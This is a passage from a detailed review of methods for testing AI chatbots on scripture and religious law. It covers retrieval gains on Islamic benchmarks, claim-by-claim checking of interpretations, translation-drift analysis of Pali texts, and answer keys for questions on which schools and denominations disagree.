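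The table shows the scores just before and after the researchers added retrieval. The paper reports agentic RAG scores for only two of these models.

| Model | No retrieval | RAG | Agentic RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (extra training) | 30.83% | 38.85% | 48.90% |
| ALLaM-7B (extra training) | 39.55% | 40.76% | – |
| Fanar-1-9B (extra training) | 38.18% | 41.20% | – |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.65% | 51.50% | 57.30% |

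Apart from Qwen3-4B, the models gained only one to three points from standard RAG. Gains this small may be partly chance. The paper gives two scores for Fanar-2-27B without retrieval, and in Arabic they are 2.2 points apart (48.2% and 50.4%), about as much as RAG added in that language. The gains from agentic RAG are larger and more convincing, but it is slower. With it, Qwen3-4B made six tool calls per question on average and took 3.45 seconds to answer instead of 0.52.

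The researchers also looked at 36 questions that Qwen3-4B failed with standard RAG but got right with agentic RAG. The model had left 24 of them unanswered and got 12 wrong with standard RAG. The researchers don't report how many answers went from right to wrong. They give the full breakdown into correct, incorrect and not attempted only for models without retrieval, so the results don't show whether retrieval made wrong answers rarer overall.

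A correct answer in this test may not rest on a retrieved verse either. The corpus contained only the Qur'an, but the largest groups of questions were on inheritance law (26.4%), other areas of Islamic law (17.4%) and the life of the Prophet (11.4%). The Qur'an gives the main inheritance shares, but many details of law and biography come from hadith and later works. For those details, the model had to rely on its memory or its training. A corpus with hadith and legal texts might have produced larger gains.

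The models in these experiments were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The leading commercial models of late 2026 know far more without retrieval, so retrieval has less to add, but they are also better at searching and reading. We can't tell from these results which effect is larger. Khalila and colleagues write that large models benefited most from RAG, but they didn't run any model without it, so they could not have measured the benefit.

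### How far retrieval helps

Kadous and colleagues argue that "with grounding, fabrication can be driven very low in practice". Their main evidence is the set of 34 Ramadan answers with no fabrications, but 34 answers are too few to show a low rate. The set also has no comparison with the same model without its search tools, so it can't show that retrieval was the reason for the lack of fabrications.

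Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, are more pessimistic. They gave nine models questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised the scores of five models and lowered the scores of the other four. They conclude that prompting can't replace missing knowledge, and that developers should train models on large collections of Islamic legal texts.

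A model that knows little law may also search for the wrong term or overlook an exception in the passage it finds, but the experiment did not test this because none of the nine models had a search tool. In an earlier study of American legal research tools, which Elmahjub and colleagues cite, two tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone. Retrieval seems to have reduced errors there, but many remained.

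When Ansari was later tested on the same benchmark with its search tools, graders flagged 21.4% of its answers as hallucinations, almost the same as the 21.3% for GPT-5 without retrieval. The benchmark defines hallucination broadly and counts every incorrect answer, even one that contains no invented verse or hadith. Just over half of Ansari's flagged answers were in this category, so the result is compatible with a low rate of fabricated quotations.

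The two teams also give different reasons why questions at the benchmark's middle level of difficulty are hard. This was Ansari's worst level, with 43.6% correct, against about 54% for GPT-5. Kadous and colleagues say these questions require subtle legal reasoning more than retrieval. Elmahjub and colleagues say they require exact knowledge of the texts, such as the full list of conditions for a contract. If Elmahjub and colleagues are right, a search that returned the correct page should help a lot. Ansari's low score may then mean that its corpus lacks the page or that its search missed it, and researchers could check the logs to find out which.

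Retrieval helps most clearly with exact quotation. In the study by Alghifari and colleagues, letting small models look up verses in a database raised their accuracy above 95%, and the Gemma model in IslamicEval's first task quoted a larger share of its verses and hadiths correctly with RAG. Retrieval helps less with short factual questions, since even the best system on IslamicFaithQA got 43% of the questions wrong or left them unanswered. There is little evidence on whether it helps with legal reasoning.

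The two positions are closer than they seem, because Kadous and colleagues themselves call grounding "necessary but not sufficient". They changed Ansari's underlying model partly because the earlier one was weaker at deep reasoning, even with the search tools. Measuring what retrieval adds would require running Ansari's current model on the same legal questions with and without the search tools, and counting invented quotations separately from other mistakes.

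## Testing interpretation and translation

A chatbot's explanations are harder to check than its quotations because testers have no single text to compare them with. It helps to ask narrower questions, such as who speaks a line or what a named commentator thought of it.

### Misleading answers with accurate quotations

A tester can ask who speaks a line and whether the book endorses that speaker. For example, a chatbot might offer "Though thy beginning was small, yet thy latter end should greatly increase" (Job 8:7) to someone opening a shop as God's promise. But the speaker is Bildad, one of Job's friends, and at the end of the book God rebukes the friends for what they said about him.

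A chatbot can also credit a commentator with a view he rejected, because many commentators set out an opponent's case before answering it. In his commentary on the Bhagavad Gita, the philosopher Shankara describes the view that liberation requires ritual action as well as knowledge, then argues against it. A test would need to ask whether Shankara accepts this view, because a chatbot that wrongly thinks he does could still correctly answer that he discusses it.

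Chatbots sometimes present a minority reading as the common one. For example, the Qur'an doesn't name the son whom Abraham prepares to sacrifice in 37:102. Al-Tabari, who wrote one of the most respected early commentaries, thought it was Isaac, but most Muslims today believe it was Ishmael. The tester should ask separately whom al-Tabari names and whom most Muslims name.

Old words can also acquire modern meanings. In many English translations of Qur'an 99:7, whoever does "an atom's weight" of good will see it, and a chatbot might take this as a reference to atomic physics. The Arabic word, *dharra*, is also the modern Arabic word for an atom, but early commentators understood it as a tiny ant or a speck of dust. A test question should therefore specify a period, for example by asking what commentators before 1800 took *dharra* to mean.

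### Splitting an explanation into claims

Most explanations mix true and false statements, so the tester should judge each statement separately:

1. Divide the answer into claims that could be true or false independently of each other.
2. Decide which text would settle each claim, such as the verse, the surrounding passage or a named commentary.
3. Copy out the relevant lines from that text.
4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

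Suppose a chatbot answers: "In Qur'an 37:102, Abraham tells his son Isaac that he has dreamt of sacrificing him. Al-Tabari and Ibn Kathir both identify the son as Isaac, and commentators agree on this." Ibn Kathir was a fourteenth-century commentator.

| Claim | Text to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham tells his son about the dream | Qur'an 37:102 | Supported |
| The verse names the son as Isaac | Qur'an 37:102 | Contradicted (it gives no name) |
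| Al-Tabari identifies him as Isaac | Al-Tabari's commentary | Supported |
| Ibn Kathir identifies him as Isaac | Ibn Kathir's commentary | Contradicted (he argues for Ishmael) |
| Commentators agree | Both commentaries | Contradicted |

The answer fails because a reader would get the wrong idea of what most Muslims believe. Its score of two out of five is less informative than it looks, because it depends on how the tester divides the answer into claims. Splitting the first claim in two (Abraham had a dream, and he told his son about it) would raise the score from 40% to 50% without changing the answer. It is better to report whether an answer contains an important contradicted claim, and which one.

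Checking a claim about what "most commentators" think requires a list of commentaries, which the tester should choose beforehand. The tester should also record "not found" separately from "contradicted", since a commentator may discuss the point under a different verse.

This method misses omissions. An answer that accurately reported only al-Tabari's view would pass every check and still mislead. So the tester also needs a short list of points that a good answer must include. For this question, the points would be that the verse gives no name, that early commentators disagreed, and that most Muslims now say it was Ishmael.

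### Finding the commentary and the commentator's own words

A person or program checking claims this way has to find the right part of a commentary and distinguish the commentator's words from those he quotes. *DharmaBench* (Golan Hashiloni, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on both skills, using Buddhist texts in Sanskrit and Classical Tibetan.

For the first skill, models had to decide whether a commentary passage explained a given verse. In one pair, the verse compares the mind to an elephant tied with the rope of mindfulness, and the commentary calls mindfulness a rope because it is the means of binding. The best models got 99.25% of the Sanskrit pairs and 97.75% of the Tibetan pairs right. But the false pairs combined verses and commentaries at random, so models could identify true pairs by looking for shared words such as "rope". The test would be harder if the false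 pairs matched each verse with the commentary on the next verse.

Models did much worse at marking where quotations from other works begin and end. The best score was 72.6% in Sanskrit and 76.2% in Tibetan, even though the scoring allowed partial overlaps. In Tibetan, 60.1% of the texts contained no quotations, so a program that marked nothing would have scored 60.1%. Nine of the eleven models prompted for the task scored lower than that. A model that can't tell where a quotation ends may easily attribute an opponent's view to the commentator. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

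None of DharmaBench's 13 tasks requires a model to write an explanation, so a high score doesn't show that it can explain a text.

### An evaluation of Islamic essays

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* tests longer explanations. Researchers took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars and asked GPT-4o, Ansari and the Qatari model Fanar to write an essay on each. OpenAI's o3 model then graded the 150 essays from 1 to 5 on structure, focus, clarity, originality, Islamic accuracy and use of sources. It could look up verses, search the web and read web pages. It marked references as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, and deducted points for all but the confirmed ones.

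One of Fanar's essays cited Qur'an 2:282 as evidence that men and women have equal capacity to testify. The verse does concern testimony, but it calls for two male witnesses to a debt or, if two men are not available, one man and two women. The essay's link led to a different verse, 65:2, which is about divorce. The grader checked both verses and refuted the claim.

That verdict is right for the claim as Fanar made it, but a more careful version of the claim could pass. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim argued that 2:282 gives instructions for documenting a debt and does not limit the evidence a judge may accept. An essay that attributed this argument to him would contain a real interpretation that a tester could check in his work.

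A second grading program compared the three essays on each title and chose the best and worst for clarity, accuracy, tone and depth. The table shows its choices for accuracy next to o3's scores.

| System | Islamic accuracy | Use of sources | Average of all six scores | Chosen as most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.38 | 3.90 | 8 of 50 |
| Ansari | 3.68 | 3.32 | 3.79 | 42 of 50 |
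| Fanar | 2.76 | 1.82 | 3.04 | 0 of 50 |

Fanar was the weakest system by both methods. For accuracy, GPT-4o had the higher average score, but Ansari won most of the direct comparisons. The results don't show which method is closer to what scholars would have decided, so the test can't settle the order of the top two.

The overall averages also make it harder to see the errors that matter most here, because four of the six scores are for general style and content. Fanar averaged just above 3 even though it scored 1.82 for its use of sources. Its accuracy was lowest, at 2.30, on essays about Qur'anic commentary.

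The test was in English, which probably disadvantaged Fanar because its developers built it mainly for Arabic. The grader came from the same company as GPT-4o, and only one person reviewed its work. All three systems have since changed, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

The grader's freedom to search the web is a weakness of the method. When an essay described birthday celebrations as "not explicitly forbidden", the grader marked this as only partially confirmed because a ruling on the website IslamQA forbids them. That one ruling became the standard for the claim. A tester can avoid this by choosing in advance which commentaries and reference works the grader may use.

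### Questions tied to a named work

*IslamicTurathBench* builds that choice into its questions. Its 3,465 questions come from the 35 classical works and, where scholars differ, name the book, author or school. One question is whether a woman may act as an agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife, "according to the stronger view in the Shafi'i school". Without that phrase, several answers could be right.

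Of the questions, 2,276 are multiple-choice, 417 supply a passage to explain, and 772 require an answer from memory. For 32 of the last group, the key accepts any answers from a fixed list. Naming the source didn't prevent mistakes in the keys. Experts rechecked 462 suspicious questions and corrected 112, changing the model answer in 78 of them.

The test covered ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 88.9%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 82.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted candidate questions and other Gemini models helped grade the written answers, which might have favoured Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro also led by nine percentage points on multiple choice, where software compared the chosen letter with the answer key.

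The table gives the average scores of all ten systems.

| Format | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 84.7% | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| Explaining a supplied passage | 93.2% | 86.2% | 73.4% |
| Answering from memory | 67.9% | 53.4% | 50.9% |

Having the passage helped the systems a great deal at every level, but scores for explaining it fell by almost 20 points between the beginner and advanced questions. Even with the right passage, the systems often explained it incompletely or incorrectly, which supports the view that retrieval alone is not enough for difficult interpretation.

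Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without consulting other sources. They scored 74.8% from memory, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions. With a passage supplied, they scored only 63.2%, compared with 92.8% for Gemini. The professors are unlikely to read classical Arabic that badly. They may have written shorter answers than the graders expected, or emphasised different points from those in the answer key. The written-answer scores may therefore partly measure how closely an answer resembles the key.

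All the legal works are by Shafi'i authors, so the results are weak evidence of how well models know the other schools. A tester should also ask some of the questions without naming the school, to see whether the chatbot names it or presents the Shafi'i view as the view of all Muslims.

### The Gita and the Hebrew Bible

Naming a commentator works for other scriptures too. Jews and Christians disagree about the identity of the suffering servant in Isaiah 53, but "Whom does Rashi take the servant to be?" has a clear answer, because Rashi, the medieval Jewish commentator, identifies him as the people of Israel. For the Gita, a tester could ask how Shankara and a commentator from a devotional school each explain a verse, then check that the chatbot doesn't mix up the two explanations.

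Experts' judgements of whether a verse suits a situation are less consistent. In *Spiritual-LLM* (Kapuriya, Singh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose Gita verses for people seeking emotional support. Three experts from the Hare Krishna movement (ISKCON) then rated how well 100 of these verses suited the situation, as low, medium or high. Their agreement score was only 0.245, where 0 is chance, even though they shared a tradition and its authorised commentary.

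Kapuriya and colleagues take this as a sign that the verses suited the users' questions. But the figure measures only whether the experts agreed with each other, and they could have agreed that a verse was a poor choice. The study also didn't test whether GPT-4o's explanations matched the commentary. The experts could have judged that more easily by looking up what the commentator wrote about each verse.

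### Judging a translation against several others

When a chatbot translates a verse itself, its wording may match no published version and still be correct. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, looked for real errors in four models' translations of 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. They treated English translations by three monks, Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi, as a range of acceptable renderings. Their method has four steps:

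1. Each model translates every passage without seeing the human translations or the wider context.
2. Software converts the four English versions (the model's and the three monks') into embeddings and averages the monks' embeddings to find their centre.
3. It divides the distance from the model's version to the centre by the average distance from the monks' versions to the centre. The result is called the drift.
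4. If the drift is above 1.5, three other language models compare the translation with the Pali and the monks' versions, without knowing which model wrote it. They label it a valid variation, a minor error or a major error, and the majority decides.

Suppose the monks' translations lie 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 from their centre, an average of 0.20. A model's translation at a distance of 0.36 has a drift of 1.8 (0.36 / 0.20), so it goes to the judges. They count an error as major if it would materially mislead someone who read only that translation.

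A drift above 1 is normal for a good translation. The monks' versions determine the centre, so they lie closer to it than a fourth version of the same kind would. If four translators varied independently and equally, with variance *v*, the expected squared distance from the centre of three would be (1 − 1/3)*v* for each of those three and (1 + 1/3)*v* for the fourth. The second is twice the first, so the fourth translator's drift would be about √2, or 1.41. The threshold of 1.5 is only slightly higher, so we should expect many valid translations to exceed it.

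Of the 6,800 translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. The judges considered 865 of these (72%) valid and found minor errors in 169 and major errors in another 169.

| Drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Two passages show why the last step is necessary. In one, the daughters of Mara, the tempter, offer to capture the Buddha for their father. In Sujato's version they promise, "We'll tie him up and bring him back". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 both wrote that the daughters would bind "you", which makes their father the prisoner. One of the two translations had a drift of 2.48. In the other passage, a monk explains why he doesn't put off his practice. One model's terse translation, "therefore I beg without having enjoyed",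 had a higher drift of 4.67, but the judges correctly accepted it because only the style was unusual.

### How many errors the models made

The table shows the major errors for each model. The last column gives them as a share of all 1,700 passages.

| Model | Drift above 1.5 | Major errors among these | Major errors among all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 4.0% | At least 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 7.0% | At least 1.1% |
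| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 8.6% | At least 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 27.6% | At least 6.8% |

Grok was clearly the worst, but the uncertainty ranges of the other three overlap. Missing text was the most common major error, with 52 cases, 48 of them Grok's. Mistranslated doctrinal terms (35) and confusion about who does what (22) came next. Some of these errors read naturally. Sujato has a speaker decline to "advertise my own virtues", but Claude and Grok had him decline to praise "unworthy things" or "unrighteous things".

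The last column gives minimum figures because the judges didn't see translations with a drift of 1.5 or less. One author checked 200 of those and found three major errors (1.5%). At that rate, the 5,597 translations below the threshold would contain about 84 major errors, half as many as the judges found above it. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 240.

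In a separate check, the judges missed 5 of the 15 major errors that the author had marked. Both the judges and the author could see each translation's drift score. The judges were instructed not to assume that an unusual translation was wrong, but a high score may still have made them more likely to mark errors. The judging could therefore account for part of the rise in errors with drift. Hiding the score would have been easy and made the result more convincing.

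Most major errors were specific to one model. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, only 18 had major errors from two or more models. The true overlap may be larger, because some of the other models' translations of these passages fell below the threshold and were not judged. Still, a tester with no Pali expert on the team could compare several models' translations and send the passages where they disagree to a specialist.

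### Applying the method to other scriptures

*PaliBench* (2026), which compares translations by ten models with several human translations, suggests using the same approach for Biblical Hebrew, Sanskrit and Classical Arabic, wherever enough independent translations exist. The Bible and the Qur'an have plenty in English, but the choice of translations matters, because a sound Catholic rendering could look like an outlier if it is compared only with Protestant Bibles.

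Drift alone would not reliably catch single-word errors. "The Word was a god" differs from the usual ending of John 1:1 by one short word, so its embedding would probably stay close to the others. For verses like this, the tester should list the disputed words beforehand and check them directly, regardless of drift.

A chatbot can show low drift and still hide disagreements between translators. *PaliBench* reports that most models translate near the centre of the human range, which may flatten real differences of interpretation. A user who asks what a disputed verse means would then get a middle version with no sign that translators disagree. Testers can check for this by asking the chatbot how two named translators render the verse and why they differ.

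## Writing answer keys where believers disagree

On many religious questions, no single answer would satisfy all believers, so a tester has to decide which answers to count as correct. Suppose a Muslim dies abroad and relatives at home want to hold a funeral prayer without the body. The four main Sunni schools all discuss the Prophet Muhammad's prayer in Medina for the Negus, a ruler who had died in Abyssinia. Shafi'is and Hanbalis conclude that Islamic law provides for a funeral prayer for an absent person. Malikis and Hanafis hold that it does not, because they regard the prayer for the Negus as a privilege of the Prophet.

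The example comes from FiqhQA, the dataset that Atif and colleagues built for their study of Islamic rulings. A tester can handle such a question in four ways: leave it out, write a separate key for each school, give credit for covering the main positions fairly, or give credit for presenting sources without a ruling. The choice can decide whether an answer passes. Take two possible answers:

- Answer A: "It is prescribed, because the Prophet prayed for the Negus."
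- Answer B: "Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold that it is prescribed, because al-Bukhari reports that the Prophet prayed for the Negus. Hanafis and Malikis hold that it is not, because they see that prayer as the Prophet's privilege."

| Key | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed questions only | Not asked | Not asked |
| Hanafi | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Maliki | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Shafi'i | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
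| Hanbali | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Main positions covered | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sources and no ruling | Fail | Pass |

The marks for the four schools use FiqhQA's scale, on which 1 is wrong, 2 is partly correct and 3 is fully correct. Answer B would probably get a 2 under each school's key, because an answer can lose marks for extra information even when it is relevant. Both answers would then average 2 across the four schools, although only B explains the disagreement. Separate keys for each school work only if the prompt names the school.

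### Leaving disputed questions out

The simplest approach is to ask only about points on which believers agree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) leaves out the sacraments, church government, details of the end times and current political disputes, because Christians have no wide consensus on them. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) avoids disputes by giving full marks to any answer that mentions religion, whether or not the answer is correct.

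Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) turned to undisputed questions for *FaithfulBench* after another approach failed. The benchmark scores moral advice to believers from −1 to +1, according to whether it upholds the user's own tradition. The first Protestant version had 100 situations from six denominational families and a single guide to Protestant counsel. With the guide in their prompts, models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran situations and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The team concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guide resembled. The Methodist situations may also have been harder, but either way the overall average was a poor measure of advice to Protestants in general.

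For the second version, a language model answered 50 everyday pastoral questions seven times, each time using only the authoritative texts of a different Protestant tradition. The concrete advice was the same for 39 questions, differed only in emphasis for three, and in substance for eight. The test uses 36 of the 39, leaving out one that none of the texts addressed and two that divide mainline and evangelical churches.

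This gives a clean key, but the eight questions with real disagreement were about matters on which a believer might well want advice, such as oaths, the use of force, money and the household. The team therefore calls the Protestant score an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. Models from one family also wrote and compared all seven sets of answers. If they tend to understate differences between churches, the true level of agreement is lower than 78%.

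### One key for each school

Writing a separate answer key for each school keeps the disputed questions in the test. Atif and colleagues extracted rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, which sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools topic by topic. GPT-4o turned the rulings into Arabic questions and answers and translated them into English, and people checked both versions. The dataset has 120 questions on prayer, fasting, purity, almsgiving, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce, which makes 960 items across two languages and four schools.

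The team tested six models in 2025, all of them now old. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for the best three.

| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
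| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% | 28% |

The other three models averaged 15% to 24% in English and 6% to 9% in Arabic.

In English, GPT-4o scored 19 percentage points higher for the Hanafi school than for the Maliki, a difference of about 23 of the 120 questions. A single answer key would have hidden this gap. Atif and colleagues write that Gemini showed no such disparity, but by their own figures its gap was 16 points. They suspect that the web has more Hanafi material, for example on IslamQA.org.

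Errors in the answer keys could also explain the gap. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, but errors may remain in the keys for the other schools, so a correct Maliki answer could be marked wrong. However, the English questions are translations of the Arabic ones, so faulty keys should produce a similar gap in both languages. GPT-4o's gap in Arabic was only four points, or about five questions, so training data is the likelier explanation for that model.

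The drop from English to Arabic is less severe than it looks. GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46% to 28%, but its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the decline was matched by an increase in "partly correct" answers, and some answers in that group were marked down only for adding information.

Abdelaal and colleagues object that one model generated FiqhQA's answers, which risks circular evaluation. The objection isn't entirely fair, because the rulings came from the encyclopedia. But GPT-4o worded the answer key, was one of the models tested, and graded the results, which may partly explain its five-point lead over Gemini in English.

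Other tests use one reference answer without specifying a school. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Islamic finance in Arabic, has a language model compare each answer with a single reference fatwa. If the fatwa follows one school, a sound answer from another can lose marks. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that datasets built from a single source of fatwas can create a "legal monoculture". Their own benchmark covers four Sunni and three Shi'i schools, and they argue that graders should judge whether an answer's reasoning is coherent by the methods of the relevant school.

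An answer key based on one school of Islamic law is reasonable for a chatbot whose users nearly all follow that school, such as one made for Morocco, where most people follow the Maliki school. It is a poor fit for users who don't know their school or don't follow one. Writing a separate key for each school takes more work, since someone competent in that school has to check it.

### Disagreement within a school

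Even an answer key for a single school can be too simple. The Hanbali entry for the absent funeral prayer gives the view of Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the school's founder. Ibn Taymiyya, a very influential later Hanbali, allowed the prayer only for someone who had died where nobody prayed over the body. A chatbot that gave Ibn Taymiyya's view as a Hanbali position would be right, but a grader with only the founder's view might mark it partly wrong.

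In a separate set of runs on abstention, FiqhQA's prompts told models to mention disagreement within a school only if it existed. That is sensible, but the answer key then has to record those disagreements, or the grader will treat them as extra information.

Testers can sometimes specify in the question which view they want. For example, al-Shafi'i revised many of his rulings after he moved to Egypt, and one question in *IslamicTurathBench* asks what leading scholars of his school derived from his "later doctrine".

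Schools also use the same words differently. Hanafis distinguish *fard*, an obligation whose evidence is certain, from *wajib*, one whose evidence is less certain, while the other schools mostly treat the words as synonyms. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their grading instructions didn't account for this. A tester can avoid the problem by defining each term in the key ("required, and sinful to omit") and accepting any wording with that meaning.

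Christian denominations divide in the same way. *FaithfulBench* notes the split between the two largest Lutheran churches in the United States but does not resolve it. For such cases, the key can give the standard position, any recognised minority position and a source for each. An answer that gives the minority view should get full marks if it labels it as a minority view, but lose some if it presents it as the teaching of the whole school.

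### Covering the main positions

When the user names no school, or names several, a fair account of the disagreement is often the best answer. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, gives the example of a user whose Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real. The user wants to explain the matter to both of them, so an answer that took a side would fail even if it stated that side's view perfectly.

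A key for this question needs at least two positions. Catholics hold that the baptism was valid and that nobody should repeat it. Baptists hold that baptism is for people who profess faith themselves, so most would say the boyfriend has not yet been baptised. The key should not call these the Catholic and Protestant views, because Lutherans, Anglicans, Presbyterians and Methodists also baptise infants, and some Baptist churches even admit members who were baptised only as infants.

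The tester also has to decide how finely to divide the positions. Lutherans and Presbyterians both accept the boyfriend's baptism but disagree about what baptism does. Two positions are probably enough for this user, but a question about what baptism does would need separate entries for their views.

Chao's benchmark scores answers from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including "comparative honesty", which means representing disagreement fairly and not inventing a consensus. If an answer to a question on which believers disagree misrepresents a named tradition, its total cannot exceed 74, so fluent writing cannot make up for a false account of, for example, what Catholics believe.

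A simple coverage score is the share of the key's positions that the answer describes correctly. Used alone, it rewards a chatbot for listing as many positions as possible. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a response can be diverse and still include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. The tester should therefore also measure validity, the share of the answer's positions that appear in the key. If the key has two positions and the answer gives those two plus two invented ones, coverage is 100% but validity is 50%.

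Chatbots sometimes invent positions. Kadous and colleagues report in their paper on Ansari that in mid-2025 ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred part of ablution before prayer, which no school of Islamic law teaches. If a chatbot attributed this claim to "some scholars" in an otherwise complete answer, its coverage score would not change.

Believers can also judge whether an answer covers their position. The benchmark in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) groups people by opinion, has a language model predict how well an answer represents each person on a scale of 1 to 5, and averages the ratings within each group. To catch caricatures that a checklist might miss, a tester of a scripture chatbot could ask actual Baptists and Catholics for the ratings and count a position as covered only if its group averaged at least 4.

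### False balance and whose views to list

An answer creates false balance if it presents a settled matter as open, or a marginal view as equal to the main one. Coverage keys can encourage this, because a chatbot that learns to present two sides may do so even when a question has only one.

Chao's results show some signs of it. Language models judged answers from 14 models. One prompt gave general guidance and the user's religious preferences, and another added an instruction to bring out meaningful disagreement among believers. The added instruction lowered the average score on primary doctrines, such as the Trinity, from 88.1 to 84.8. Among the 2,198 answers given with that instruction, the judges also found 54 invented claims about sources, more than any other kind of failure.

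Chao concludes that asking for comparison helps with secondary doctrines, such as baptism, on which churches differ. A prompt that combined guidance with a request for comparison averaged 90.9, up from 88.7 for a bare prompt. But the guidance alone scored 91.8, so it seems to have produced the gain. A chatbot may do better if told to describe disagreement only where a source records it.

A test can check for false balance by mixing settled questions with disputed ones. All four Sunni schools agree that the dawn prayer has two obligatory units, so an answer that says scholars differ on the number should lose marks. Without such questions, a chatbot that begins every answer with "opinions vary" could score well.

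A real disagreement may still have a settled outcome. The Talmud records many disputes between the schools of Hillel and Shammai, two rabbis of around the first century. *Mathematics of Family Planning in Talmud* (2024) notes that Jewish tradition sees lasting value in their disagreement. In practice, though, Jewish law nearly always follows Hillel. An answer that gave only the two views would be historically accurate but poor guidance, so the key should also require the chatbot to say which view prevailed.

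Deciding which positions belong in the key is harder. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes an ideal in which a model gives all "reasonable" answers, but believers disagree about which answers are reasonable. Chao's scheme treats the Trinity as a boundary of Christian belief and caps the score of an answer that denies it at 49. Jehovah's Witnesses, who reject the Trinity and consider themselves Christians, would not accept that boundary.

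Chao's categories also reflect a Protestant outlook, as the paper acknowledges. They place ordination and the sacraments among secondary matters, whereas Catholics and Orthodox Christians regard both as part of what the Church is. When a question is about Catholic teaching, the benchmark therefore marks down an answer that presents defined dogma as private opinion.

A workable rule is to list a position if it falls within the scope of the question and either a standard reference work records it or an existing religious body teaches it. Jehovah's Witnesses reject the Trinity, so their view belongs in a key for "Do all Christians believe in the Trinity?" but not in one for "What does the Nicene Creed teach?" The key should also say roughly how widespread each view is, so that the grader can mark down an answer that gives a small group the same standing as a large one. Someone from outside the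 test team should check the list for omissions. For example, a key that lists only the four Sunni schools of law leaves out the Shi'i schools.

### Sources without a ruling

Sefaria describes itself as non-denominational and says its chatbot therefore "cannot be assigned a specific denominational voice". One of its test prompts tells the chatbot to act as a Reform, Orthodox or Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbi and explain the Jewish approach to LGBTQ+ issues. When a prompt asks for a rabbinic ruling, an answer passes if it supplies relevant sources and leaves the decision to the user, and fails if it issues a ruling.

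A tester should include requests to speak as an Orthodox rabbi and requests to report what Orthodox rabbis teach. A chatbot that declines the first kind could apply the rule too broadly and refuse to describe any denomination's position.

Driving on Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest, shows how such a key might work. Orthodox rabbis forbid it except in emergencies such as saving a life. In 1950 the Conservative movement's law committee allowed people to drive to synagogue if they lived too far away to walk. Reform Judaism leaves the decision to the individual. An answer to "May I drive to synagogue on Shabbat?" could pass just by quoting the ban on kindling fire in Exodus 35:3 and explaining how the Orthodox and Conservative authorities apply it to a car engine.

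The key has to state which believers each claim covers. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a person summarised an article as saying that Jewish law forbids cheeseburgers and driving on Shabbat. A reviewer objected that the summary should have limited this to "this branch of Orthodox Judaism". The reviewer was right to ask for an attribution, but this one is too narrow as a statement about Judaism, because Orthodox Jews in general forbid both and Conservative Judaism also forbids cheeseburgers.

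*FaithfulBench* gives a reason to withhold rulings in Jewish law. Its team considered using the *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century legal code, as the standard for its Jewish questions, but decided that no single code was enough for accurate verdicts without its commentaries and later rabbinic rulings. They chose a work on ethics instead, and their material refers people with disputed questions to their own rabbi.

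The counterargument is that some users need an answer. eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah* gives the example of someone who has just dipped a dairy spoon into a meat saucepan and wants to know what to do. Five quotations from legal codes may not help a beginner in that situation. Some users of the "AI rabbi" offered by Aish, a Jewish educational organisation, complain that it doesn't always give decisive answers on Jewish law.

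A chatbot can also satisfy this kind of key with an empty answer. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* reports that several AI systems, when asked about music in Islam, gave no single ruling and repeatedly advised users to follow qualified scholars. That advice may be sound, but on its own it doesn't tell users what the scholars disagree about or why. The key should require the relevant sources and a correct account of how each side reads them.

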